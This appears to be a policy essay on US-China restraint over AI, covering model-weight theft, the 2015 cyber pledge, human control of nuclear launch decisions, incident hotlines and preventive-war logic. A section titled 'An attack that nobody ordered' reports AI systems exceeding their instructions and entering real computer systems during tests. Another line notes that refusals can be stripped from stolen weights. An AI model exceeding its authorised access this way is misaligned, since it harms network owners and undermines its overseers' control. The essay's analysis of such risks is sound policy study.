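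Open weights work reasonably well as an exchange because the developer decides what to release. Even so, in July some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, denied that Anthropic had ever called for such a ban and argued that it would not address his main worry, that an authoritarian government will build a more powerful model than America's. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights.

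### The pledge of 2015

The United States and China have tried once before to separate forbidden theft from ordinary spying. In Washington on September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property," including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors." The agreement did not cover spying for national security. Its limit was explicit but unenforceable, so what happened to it helps us judge whether a tacit version could last.

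The security company FireEye examined the results in a June 2016 report, *Red Line Drawn*. It reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting the Chinese state, and 262 break-ins since early 2013. The number of active break-ins it could see fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016.

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye saw the sharpest fall in the summer before the two presidents met. FireEye treated the pledge as one event in a longer change. Xi had been tightening control of the armed forces and punishing corruption, which probably stopped some military hackers from stealing for companies on the side. Security researchers had also been exposing Chinese operations in embarrassing detail.

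American pressure is another explanation. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers, and shortly before Xi's visit, officials told reporters they were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. This explanation fits the timing rather well. If it is right, China was responding to a red line backed by sanctions, and the pledge mostly recorded a decision China was already making.

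The hackers may instead have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and it thought the remaining operations were more focused and still successful. Thirteen groups continued to break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government tried to break into seven technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the next day. Much of the hacking also appears to have moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers many analysts consider more careful.

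By late 2018, American officials were saying openly that China had broken the pledge. That November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China's conduct went well beyond what the two countries had agreed. In December, prosecutors charged two men they linked to the Ministry of State Security with a long campaign that had reached more than 45 American technology companies. Prosecutors brought further charges in 2020, over a campaign that had grown to include Covid-19 research, and again in 2021. China denied the accusations. Washington had by then imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over the theft of trade secrets, so Beijing may have felt it had less to lose.

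The pledge is some evidence that a limit on an act can change behavior, at least while a believable threat backs it. It is weak evidence that the restraint rested on mutual expectation, because the United States said it already didn't steal for its companies and so gave up little that it could threaten to resume.

The wording would also be hard to apply to model weights, because it defines the offense by the thief's purpose. If Chinese intelligence copied an American model's weights to find out how well the model could attack Chinese networks, that would be national security spying, which the pledge allows. If the agency then gave the weights to Alibaba, the theft would become commercial. The intrusion would be the same in both cases, and the victim would probably never see what happened to the weights. The wording fits distillation even less well, because a company can do it by buying a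 service, and it is unclear whether a government that merely knows about it "knowingly supports" it.

### Would theft make the rivalry more dangerous?

There is a serious argument that stealing model weights could calm a rivalry. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, describes Chinese fear of a powerful American model that China can't use. A government in that position may see sabotage or a missile strike as its only protection. If it can copy the model instead, it won't fall so far behind and has less reason to attack. It would also know what the model can do, instead of having to guess from chip purchases and satellite photographs. On this view, stealing weights is a frightened rival's mildest option, and a limit against it might leave only worse ones.

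The reassurance from stealing a model may not last. A stolen model becomes outdated within months, so the thief would have to steal each new one, and a single improvement in security could end its access when the thief was most afraid. Stealing weights also doesn't provide the chips to run them, so two countries with the same model are still unequal if one can run ten times as many copies.

Harjas considers the same theft from the leader's side and expects it to make things worse. A laboratory with a safe lead can delay its next system to study whether people can control it. Harjas fears that the theft of an AI that can do research would erase this lead when it was most needed. Suppose the leader has a system that could build a far more powerful successor in eight months. The rival is twelve months behind and, with half the chips, would need another sixteen months after catching up, or twenty-eight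 in all. The leader could spend up to twenty months on safety and still finish first. If the rival steals the present system, it needs only sixteen months, and the leader's margin falls to eight.

Even after the theft, the rival would finish eight months behind, which might still frighten it. The leader would lose much of its reason to be patient, and could also be tempted to destroy the data centers running its stolen model before they produced anything better. But a leader that expects its models to be stolen has less reason to hurry. Harjas draws this conclusion, and wants American laboratories to stop developing more advanced models until they can keep a state's hackers out.

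Which effect dominates probably depends on what the stolen model can do. If the model is only useful for writing software and answering questions, the precedents suggest that discovery of the theft would lead to indictments, sanctions and tighter security. If the model could do AI research by itself, the victim would have a strong reason to act before the thief could use it, but might learn of the theft too late.

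## Have the United States and China drawn a line at AI in nuclear command?

The United States and China have published a joint rule that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. No joint rule they have published mentions data centers or model weights. The nuclear rule limits an act, though an unusual one, because a government that let a machine decide would be changing its own forces rather than attacking anyone. Its rival would still have a lot to fear from that change.

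Joe Biden and Xi Jinping called for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" after meeting in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the two official accounts, which use nearly the same wording on this point. The leaders "affirmed" the need for human control in the American account and "stressed" it in the Chinese one. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

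The published sentence is narrower than some summaries of it. In Shanahan's version, AI never replaces human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a launch, but the published sentence covers only the decision. It also doesn't mention AI, although it follows a passage on AI in both governments' accounts and Sullivan presented it as a statement about AI. The two accounts use almost the same words for who should decide on a nuclear launch. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) also records that both leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner." The Chinese account has no such sentence, so the two governments published no shared wording on how much military AI is prudent.

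As of mid-2026, the Lima statement was "the only concrete bilateral AI understanding to date," according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two governments also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

### What the two governments announced in 2026

Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold a new dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results of that visit. The seventh item sets up the AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents."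 The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The American fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has nearly the same text on AI as the Chinese document. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the main difference is that the American one uses "SI," for "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese document still uses "AI." Someone who took the American term literally could conclude that the channel doesn't cover ordinary AI systems.

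Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the understanding in three ways. He said people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes," that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions," and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

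The first of these rules would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the other two apply only to "major" operations, and the two governments could disagree about which operations are major. All three would cover a nuclear launch. But "involved" is weaker than "in control," since an officer who approves whatever the software recommends is involved but not in control.

The Chinese account of the same meeting doesn't mention military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should make sure that AI "always remains under human control."

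| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; prudent development of military AI | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Washington, September 2026 | An "SI" dialogue by November and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI" dialogue in November and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a person involved, according to Bessent | AI always under human control, with no mention of military use |

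The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is one American official's interview. He may well have described it accurately, since China's disarmament ambassador had told a United Nations meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. But Xi's phrase could mean several things. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that Beijing sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. To Beijing, keeping AI under human control may also mean controlling what chatbots tell Chinese citizens.

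EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. Earlier that week, his administration had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent saw no conflict between the understanding and this competition. If his account is right, the two governments agreed to limit an act but showed no interest in limiting capability. They were negotiating face to face, so they could have discussed a numerical limit on capability if either had wanted one.

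It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes November 11 remarks in which Bessent described the dialogue as already begun. Six days later, neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither Xinhua's account nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session.

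### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Several steps separate the first sign of an attack from a nuclear launch. In the United States, satellites and radars would detect incoming missiles, and officers would assess whether the attack was real. Commanders would explain the options to the president, who alone would decide. If he ordered a launch, staff would send a coded message to the crews, who would check it and fire. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so the president might have ten minutes or less to hear the options and decide. Outsiders know less about China's procedures, but its leaders would need similar steps to launch before the missiles landed.

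| Step | What AI could do | Does human control over the decision rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tell a missile launch from sunlight, debris or a satellite launch | No |
| Assessment | Combine sensor data and intelligence into an estimate that the attack is real | No |
| Advice | Draft and rank the options, and predict how the enemy would respond to each | No |
| Decision | Choose whether to launch | Yes |
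| Transmission | Find a working route for the order, or fire the missiles without a crew | Unclear |

At the decision step, the rule is about as simple as "no gas," because either a person makes the choice or a machine does. The earlier steps have no such obvious stopping point. Software can filter out one kind of false signal, then several, then produce the only summary that anyone has time to read. The president still decides at that point, but bases the decision on the software's summary.

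The best-known false alarm of the Cold War happened at the assessment step. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more than five, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so if AI had been doing his job, a person would still have decided whether to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement would therefore not have ruled out using AI in his place.

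A very accurate warning system can still mislead the person who decides. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack during a crisis is 1 in 10,000 each night, the chance that missiles are coming when the alarm sounds is only about 9 percent. The system could correctly be advertised as 99.9 percent accurate, and a president with ten minutes to decide might take that to mean that an attack was almost certainly under way.

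A leader could also decide in advance, by ordering a system to launch if it detected nuclear explosions on his territory and lost contact with the capital. A person would have made that decision, perhaps years earlier, but nobody would be able to reconsider it when the time came. The Soviet Union built something close to this, known as Perimeter, because it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders. By most accounts, Perimeter left the final step to a few officers in a deep bunker. The Lima statement doesn't specify how long before a launch a person can make the decision.

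A ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command would avoid these difficulties, and Schelling's reasoning would favor it for its simplicity. But Sun, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban unrealistic in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* and wants both countries to consider AI's benefits in these systems too. Better software could, for example, reduce false alarms or give a leader a few more minutes to think. Warning systems have also relied on automated processing for decades, so the two sides would have to agree on which software counted as AI. The most natural place for a limit is therefore the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun thinks the two countries still need to find red lines that both can accept.

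Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers the Lima statement an important point of agreement. But she also sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Both countries can do this without breaking the rule.

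### The vote at the United Nations

In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it the following month. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution, but China did not.

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons, so the American vote was not an endorsement of automated launch. The promise goes further than the Lima statement because it also covers warning and advice ("informing") and transmission ("executing").

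The main objection seems to have been that the resolution was too broad. It covered all of nuclear command, where governments want to use AI for some tasks and keep nearly everything secret. A government doesn't have to reveal anything about its satellites or software to promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It can't discuss AI in its warning systems as easily, and it may not want countries without nuclear weapons to have a say in how it runs those systems. The nuclear powers probably find it easier to accept a limit that covers only the decision, even though much of the danger lies in the other steps.

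### How much the Lima statement proves

The Lima statement gives only limited support to the argument that rivals form tacit limits around acts. It is an explicit agreement worked out by two presidents' staffs, so it doesn't show whether the two countries would have arrived at the same line without talking. It may also have put an existing practice into words, since neither government is thought to have handed launch decisions to a machine before 2024.

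Both sides also seem to have given up very little by drawing this line. No American president or Chinese leader has shown any sign of wanting to give up the most important decision he could ever make. Xi has spent years tightening his personal control of the armed forces. Each side would probably keep a person in charge of launches even if the other did not. In Korea, by contrast, each side gave up attacks that its commanders had reasons to want.

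Even a breach would give the other side little reason to respond in kind. If Washington learned that Beijing had automated its launch decisions, automating its own would raise the risk of accidental war. Washington would more likely keep its forces on higher alert or look for ways to disable the Chinese system before it could fire.

Washington would also be unlikely to learn of it. A launch order from a machine could look exactly like one from a person. The software that would reveal the difference runs on some of the most closely guarded networks in the world, and engineers could change it within hours of an inspector's visit. The act would be as distinct as a missile strike on a data center but far easier to hide.

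The limit will become better evidence if it becomes harder to keep. Faster missiles or AI-run cyberattacks on communications could leave leaders so little time that they doubted they could decide at all. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike would then have a reason to automate retaliation, as Moscow nearly did. If both sides still kept a person at the decision step, they might be doing so because each expected the other to, but fear of a malfunction would explain it just as well.

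Lonergan suggests judging the dialogue and incident channel agreed in 2026 by a more modest standard, as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She doesn't regard the agreements as arms control because they don't restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. The Lima statement is also a confidence-building measure in this sense. Even if no one can verify the statement, it does some good if it makes an American officer slightly less likely to assume that a machine caused a strange Chinese missile movement.

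For this reason, some analysts want the talks to stay modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends an exchange of technical practices, with no negotiation and no discussion of export controls. It also recommends including technical experts in each delegation, because the Geneva talks stalled.

### An attack that nobody ordered

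All the limits discussed so far assume that someone chooses whether to observe them. But an AI system could attack a foreign network because it malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fell under an outsider's control. In 2026, AI models entered real computer systems during tests. OpenAI said these systems included restricted parts of an Australian government statistics service.

A threat of retaliation can't deter such a system directly. At most, it can make the government or company responsible for it more careful. The intrusion also looks much like a deliberate one to the victim. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) warns that major powers that distrust each other could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation.

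Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for such cases in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit. Both belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019. AsiaOne reports that Sisson wants only people to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control," so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

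Both experts would extend the Lima rule from launching weapons to hacking. It would be harder to apply to hacking because the victim of a cyberattack on a nuclear command network can see which network was hit, but not whether a person approved the attack. A government could order an attack and blame its software, or it might truthfully say that its software had escaped its control and not be believed.

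A rule against any intrusion into the other side's nuclear command systems, by a person or a machine, would define a breach by its target, not by who gave the order, as Sisson's rule does. The victim can observe the target, and would only need to establish that an intrusion had happened and where it came from. The rule would still have weak points, because some satellites carry both nuclear and ordinary military messages, and each side has military reasons to want access to the other's command network.

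The two governments could also make each country responsible for damage by its AI systems, regardless of intent. Space law already makes a state liable for damage its satellites cause on the ground, even if the state did nothing wrong. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Moscow agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars. But liability works slowly, and the dangerous part of an AI incident may be over within minutes. The victim also has to know whose system caused the damage, which is usually obvious with satellites but often not with software.

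### What an incident channel can settle

Jiang describes a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what has happened. He proposes a military hotline so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

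The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create might do this, but public statements don't say who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after a warning. Christopher LaRoche argues in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria a technical event could still look like an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with part of this problem in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any signs of interference with their missile warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. Washington and Beijing could adopt a similar trigger, such as an AI system entering a nuclear command network. That is a yes-or-no condition, whereas "serious incident" leaves each side to judge what counts as serious.

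A warning also has to be believable. Suppose a victim initially thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Suppose also that a government whose system had escaped would call 90 percent of the time, and a government that had ordered the attack would make the same call 60 percent of the time as a cover story. The call should then raise the victim's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50 to 60 percent.

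Suppose the caller also provides what the victim needs to find and remove the system. If 80 percent of innocent governments would do this, but only 10 percent of guilty ones, the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises to 89 percent. The channel would therefore be most useful for passing on technical details, which are harder to fake than an apology. But governments prefer to keep these details secret, since they may reveal how the system works and how it got in. If the victim hadn't noticed the intrusion, the caller would also be admitting to something that might have gone undetected.

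A hotline works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls about the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. AsiaOne quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer." If the machines in Jiang's example need only minutes, a hotline would not stop the first exchange, though it might prevent a second.

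One difficulty for Washington is that several agencies share the work on AI and nuclear weapons, and the treasury secretary has been leading the talks, while in China the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles both subjects. Another is that private companies build and test most of the leading American systems, so the government can't report an incident until a company notices it and tells officials. Anthropic has proposed a 15-day deadline for reporting security incidents, which would be clearly better than no reporting but far too slow for a military emergency.

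Regular use might help with some of this. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum modeled partly on one in which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. They think such forums last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. That is a reasonable reading of the maritime forum, but China canceled its meetings in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. China stopped the talks when relations were at their worst, which is also when an AI incident would be easiest to misread.

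Officials who had already worked through examples together would at least share a vocabulary. An official who received a warning about a runaway AI system would know what the caller was claiming, though he would still have to decide whether to believe it. Experts from the two countries have begun to work through examples unofficially. According to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), more than 30 of them met in Dubai in November 2025 to discuss how to rank AI risks and what each side means by "loss of control."

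## Would limits on acts survive if one side neared a decisive lead?

Washington and Beijing give up almost nothing by keeping a person in charge of nuclear launches, but a rule against attacking AI projects could require one of them to give up a great deal. Suppose the United States were a year away from a system that would give it a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to impose its will on China. If both governments kept to the rule, American laboratories would finish the system undisturbed, and China would have passed up its last chance to stop them. China would fear what the system could do, and the rule would not limit that.

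The most serious objection to relying on limits on acts is that they may not survive if one side nears a decisive lead. A state that held back could be letting its rival get closer each month to dictating terms. In the Korean War, leaving China's airfields beyond the Yalu alone hurt American forces, but it didn't bring China closer to dictating terms to Washington. Mutual limits also hold partly because either side can punish a breach by no longer holding back. A state with a decisive lead would have little to fear from that, so the limit would do little to protect the weaker side when it most needed protection.

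### Why the leader can't simply promise to behave

The leader could promise not to abuse its position. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains why the laggard might not believe it. War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement should always exist that both would prefer to fighting. But no authority above states can make them keep to it. A state that is growing stronger will later have the power and a reason to demand more, whatever it promises now. Its rival may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

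This can happen even if nobody is misinformed or bent on conquest. In Fearon's model, both states know each other's strength and motives perfectly. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, rather than an attack. Before the First World War, German leaders worried that a more powerful Russia would press harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. Likewise, it would be enough for Chinese leaders to expect that in a few years they would have to accept American terms on Taiwan, even if they didn't expect an American invasion.

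Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But Fearon doesn't think preventive motives alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of its growth made them more willing to risk war.

Repeated dealings often help rivals cooperate, because each can punish the other next time. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit for tat can't protect them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. Fearon uses the example to explain surprise attacks, but it applies equally to a decisive lead, which would also leave the other side unable to retaliate.

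Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains when promises fail. A side that expects to grow stronger can credibly offer its rival only what it can hand over now and what it won't be able to take back later. If that is worth less to the rival than fighting now, no offer will keep the peace. This happens when power shifts a lot in a short time.

### A laggard's choice

A small example shows how much depends on the size of the shift. Suppose a laggard that fights today wins with chance p, and one that waits until tomorrow wins with chance q. Whatever the two sides are contesting is worth 1 today, and its whole future is worth F. The winner takes everything, and fighting costs the laggard c. Fighting today is then worth

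p(1 + F) − c

If the laggard waits, the most it can get today is everything in dispute, which the leader might hand over to keep the peace. Tomorrow the leader will offer only enough to prevent a fight. That is qF − c, or nothing if qF − c is negative. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + max(0, qF − c)

The table assumes that the laggard has an even chance today (p = 0.5) and that F is 10.

| Chance of winning tomorrow | Cost of fighting | Fighting today | Waiting, at most | Better choice |
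|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 1 | 4.5 | 4.7 | Wait |
| 40% | 1 | 4.5 | 4.0 | Fight |
| 40% | 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | Fight |
| 40% | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Wait |
| 0% | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Wait |

A peaceful deal is possible if the laggard's chance of winning a fight will fall from 50 to 47 percent, but not if it will fall below the dividing line of 45 percent, say to 40. Raising the damage from fighting from 1 to 3 makes no difference, because it also weakens the laggard's threat to fight tomorrow and so reduces what the leader must offer then. But once the damage reaches 4.5, waiting is at least as good for the laggard as fighting now, however far its chances will fall. So threatening slightly harsher retaliation might not prevent a fight, though threatening ruin would.

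Peace isn't guaranteed even in the first row. The laggard would wait only if the leader conceded at least 80 percent of what is at stake today, and a government that expects to win soon may see no reason to concede that much.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the fall from 50 to 40 percent came in four equal steps, with a chance to bargain before each one, the leader could compensate the laggard each time, and no single step would make fighting worthwhile. Gradual progress therefore helps limits on acts, because it gives the laggard less reason to attack at any particular moment, but it undermines capability thresholds, because no single improvement is clearly the breach.

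The example leaves out that real fights seldom settle everything, that governments have to guess at p and q, and that an AI system could escape control and ruin both sides. It also assumes that the leader will make all the demands tomorrow. In one of Powell's versions, the declining side makes the offers and so keeps whatever is saved by avoiding war. If the states care enough about the future, that side fights only when its chance of winning drops by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stakes that fighting destroys. If war would destroy a fifth, the drop has to exceed 25 percentage points instead of 5, and if war would destroy half, no drop is large enough. The exact numbers depend too much on these assumptions to be reliable, but in both versions a large, sudden shift is dangerous and the prospect of a ruinous war is a reason to wait.

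"Fighting" could also mean something much smaller than a war. China might lose nearly everything it values if it launched a missile strike on Virginia. It might lose very little by spoiling a training run with a cyberattack, though it would also achieve less. A limit on missile strikes could therefore survive a shift in power that ended any limit on covert sabotage.

### How large a shift to expect

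Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, expect an enormous shift. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, they compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If they are right, q falls close to zero, and a laggard that can easily sabotage the project has a strong reason to do so. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. It concludes that the same assumptions that seem to justify a race also make it extremely dangerous, partly because racing would raise the risk of war between great powers.

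Mazarr expects gradual, uneven progress, which would mean many small falls in q instead of one large one. He thinks many of advanced AI's benefits will take years to have much effect, because people still have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. Biology and strategic decision-making may involve too much complexity and chance for even a very intelligent system to achieve its goals. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage.

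Mazarr wrote in early 2026. By one estimate, OpenAI's models have since improved at predicting text about seven times as fast as before. That is a reason to be less confident that change will be slow and gradual, but it doesn't refute him. His argument is mostly about how long it takes to turn a better model into military or economic power, and replacing an army's missiles takes much longer than improving a model.

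Delaney takes a middle position. He thinks a small gap could grow quickly once one side automated its research. But if progress stayed fairly slow, or if China could keep stealing model weights, China might be confident of catching up and see no need to attack, though its shortage of chips could still leave it behind.

Delaney's estimates are nonetheless discouraging for a limit on sabotage. Leaving aside whether the United States would back down, they imply a 42 percent chance that China would both fear losing nearly all its power and resort to serious sabotage. He thinks the limit would probably break if China had that fear.

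### What nuclear weapons change

In a chapter on AI for the Perry World House collection, Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence won't undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. For the same reason, even enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't allow one nuclear power to conquer another.

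To escape this, a state would need either a near-perfect defense or a first strike that left its enemy unable to retaliate. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the operation beforehand. The other side could make a first strike harder by adding decoys or moving weapons at random, and Fearon mentions a suggestion that submarines could hide in Lake Baikal or Lake Superior. It could also get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling bombs in.

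In the example's terms, Fearon expects war to remain too destructive to be worth starting and the laggard's future to be tolerable, because a leader that can't safely invade can't take everything. Both give the laggard reason to wait. His argument seems strong, and Delaney agrees that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead. But it applies best when a country's survival is at stake. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that matters less to its opponent, and says that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. In such a war, each side might attack the other's data centers, whatever it believed about superintelligence.

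Nuclear weapons also do little to enforce a limit on quiet sabotage, because no president would risk losing American cities over a corrupted training run, and China's leaders know that.

### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, thinks that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts about AI. A government that wrongly expects its rival to win everything next year has the same reason to attack as one that expects it correctly. His example is Japan, which went into a disastrous war out of desperation in 1941. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel something similar if they faced a decisive loss in the AI race. But they might also stay calm, either because they expected to put American inventions to better use or because they doubted that Washington could control what a private laboratory had built.

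Mueller doesn't expect AI to make deterrence of major wars much less reliable, since leaders usually avoid risks that they recognize as large. He is more worried about small attacks that seem cheap and easy to conceal. A threat to respond in kind may not prevent them, because a state that is losing the race might gladly lose its own AI program if the leader lost its more advanced one. This is a problem for any limit that depends on retaliation in kind, and the ability to retaliate in kind is supposed to be one of the advantages of limits on acts.

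Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and judge war unlikely in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, develops a framework of variables that increase or reduce the pressure to attack. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the later version as finding that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI." This creates a dilemma for government advisers, because officials can't prepare for powerful AI unless someone convinces them it is coming, but convincing them may make an attack more likely. Mueller advises Washington not to oversell AI's military potential, though he admits that companies looking for investors have strong reasons to oversell it.

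Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent one. This reverses the usual worry, and the commitment problem may explain it. Once a leader has the technology, it becomes the side with worsening prospects, because its advantage will shrink as its rival catches up. Its new weapons might also lead it to expect fewer losses from fighting. A limit on attacking data centers would then protect the laggard, and the leader would be tempted to break it.

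Low odds of war are consistent with a 42 percent chance of serious sabotage, since most sabotage wouldn't start a war. But experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues at the other.

### Limits on how a lead may be used

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could reassure its rivals without giving up its lead. They want it to commit not to "trample" other countries (threaten their survival) even if it could. This would also be a limit on acts, but it would restrain the leader after it has won.

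They acknowledge that a government's record today is weak evidence of how it would behave with no one able to oppose it, and that its leaders or their aims may change. In their basic model, an aggressive state keeps its word only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominance, which could be huge. Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't help, because an aggressive state would also spend it, then wait until it was strong enough to break its promise.

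Some of their proposals are meant to make the penalty real. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host country would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that define how its AI systems should behave. Congress could tighten its control over the use of force. More speculatively, engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack.

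A rival would struggle to check most of this. It would have to know that the systems it could see would refuse to help and that no others existed. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything Washington could do before gaining a decisive lead that would bind it afterwards. But he notes that Washington might not want to use such a lead against China. A confrontation would divert resources from American growth and, if a few Chinese warheads survived, put American cities at risk.

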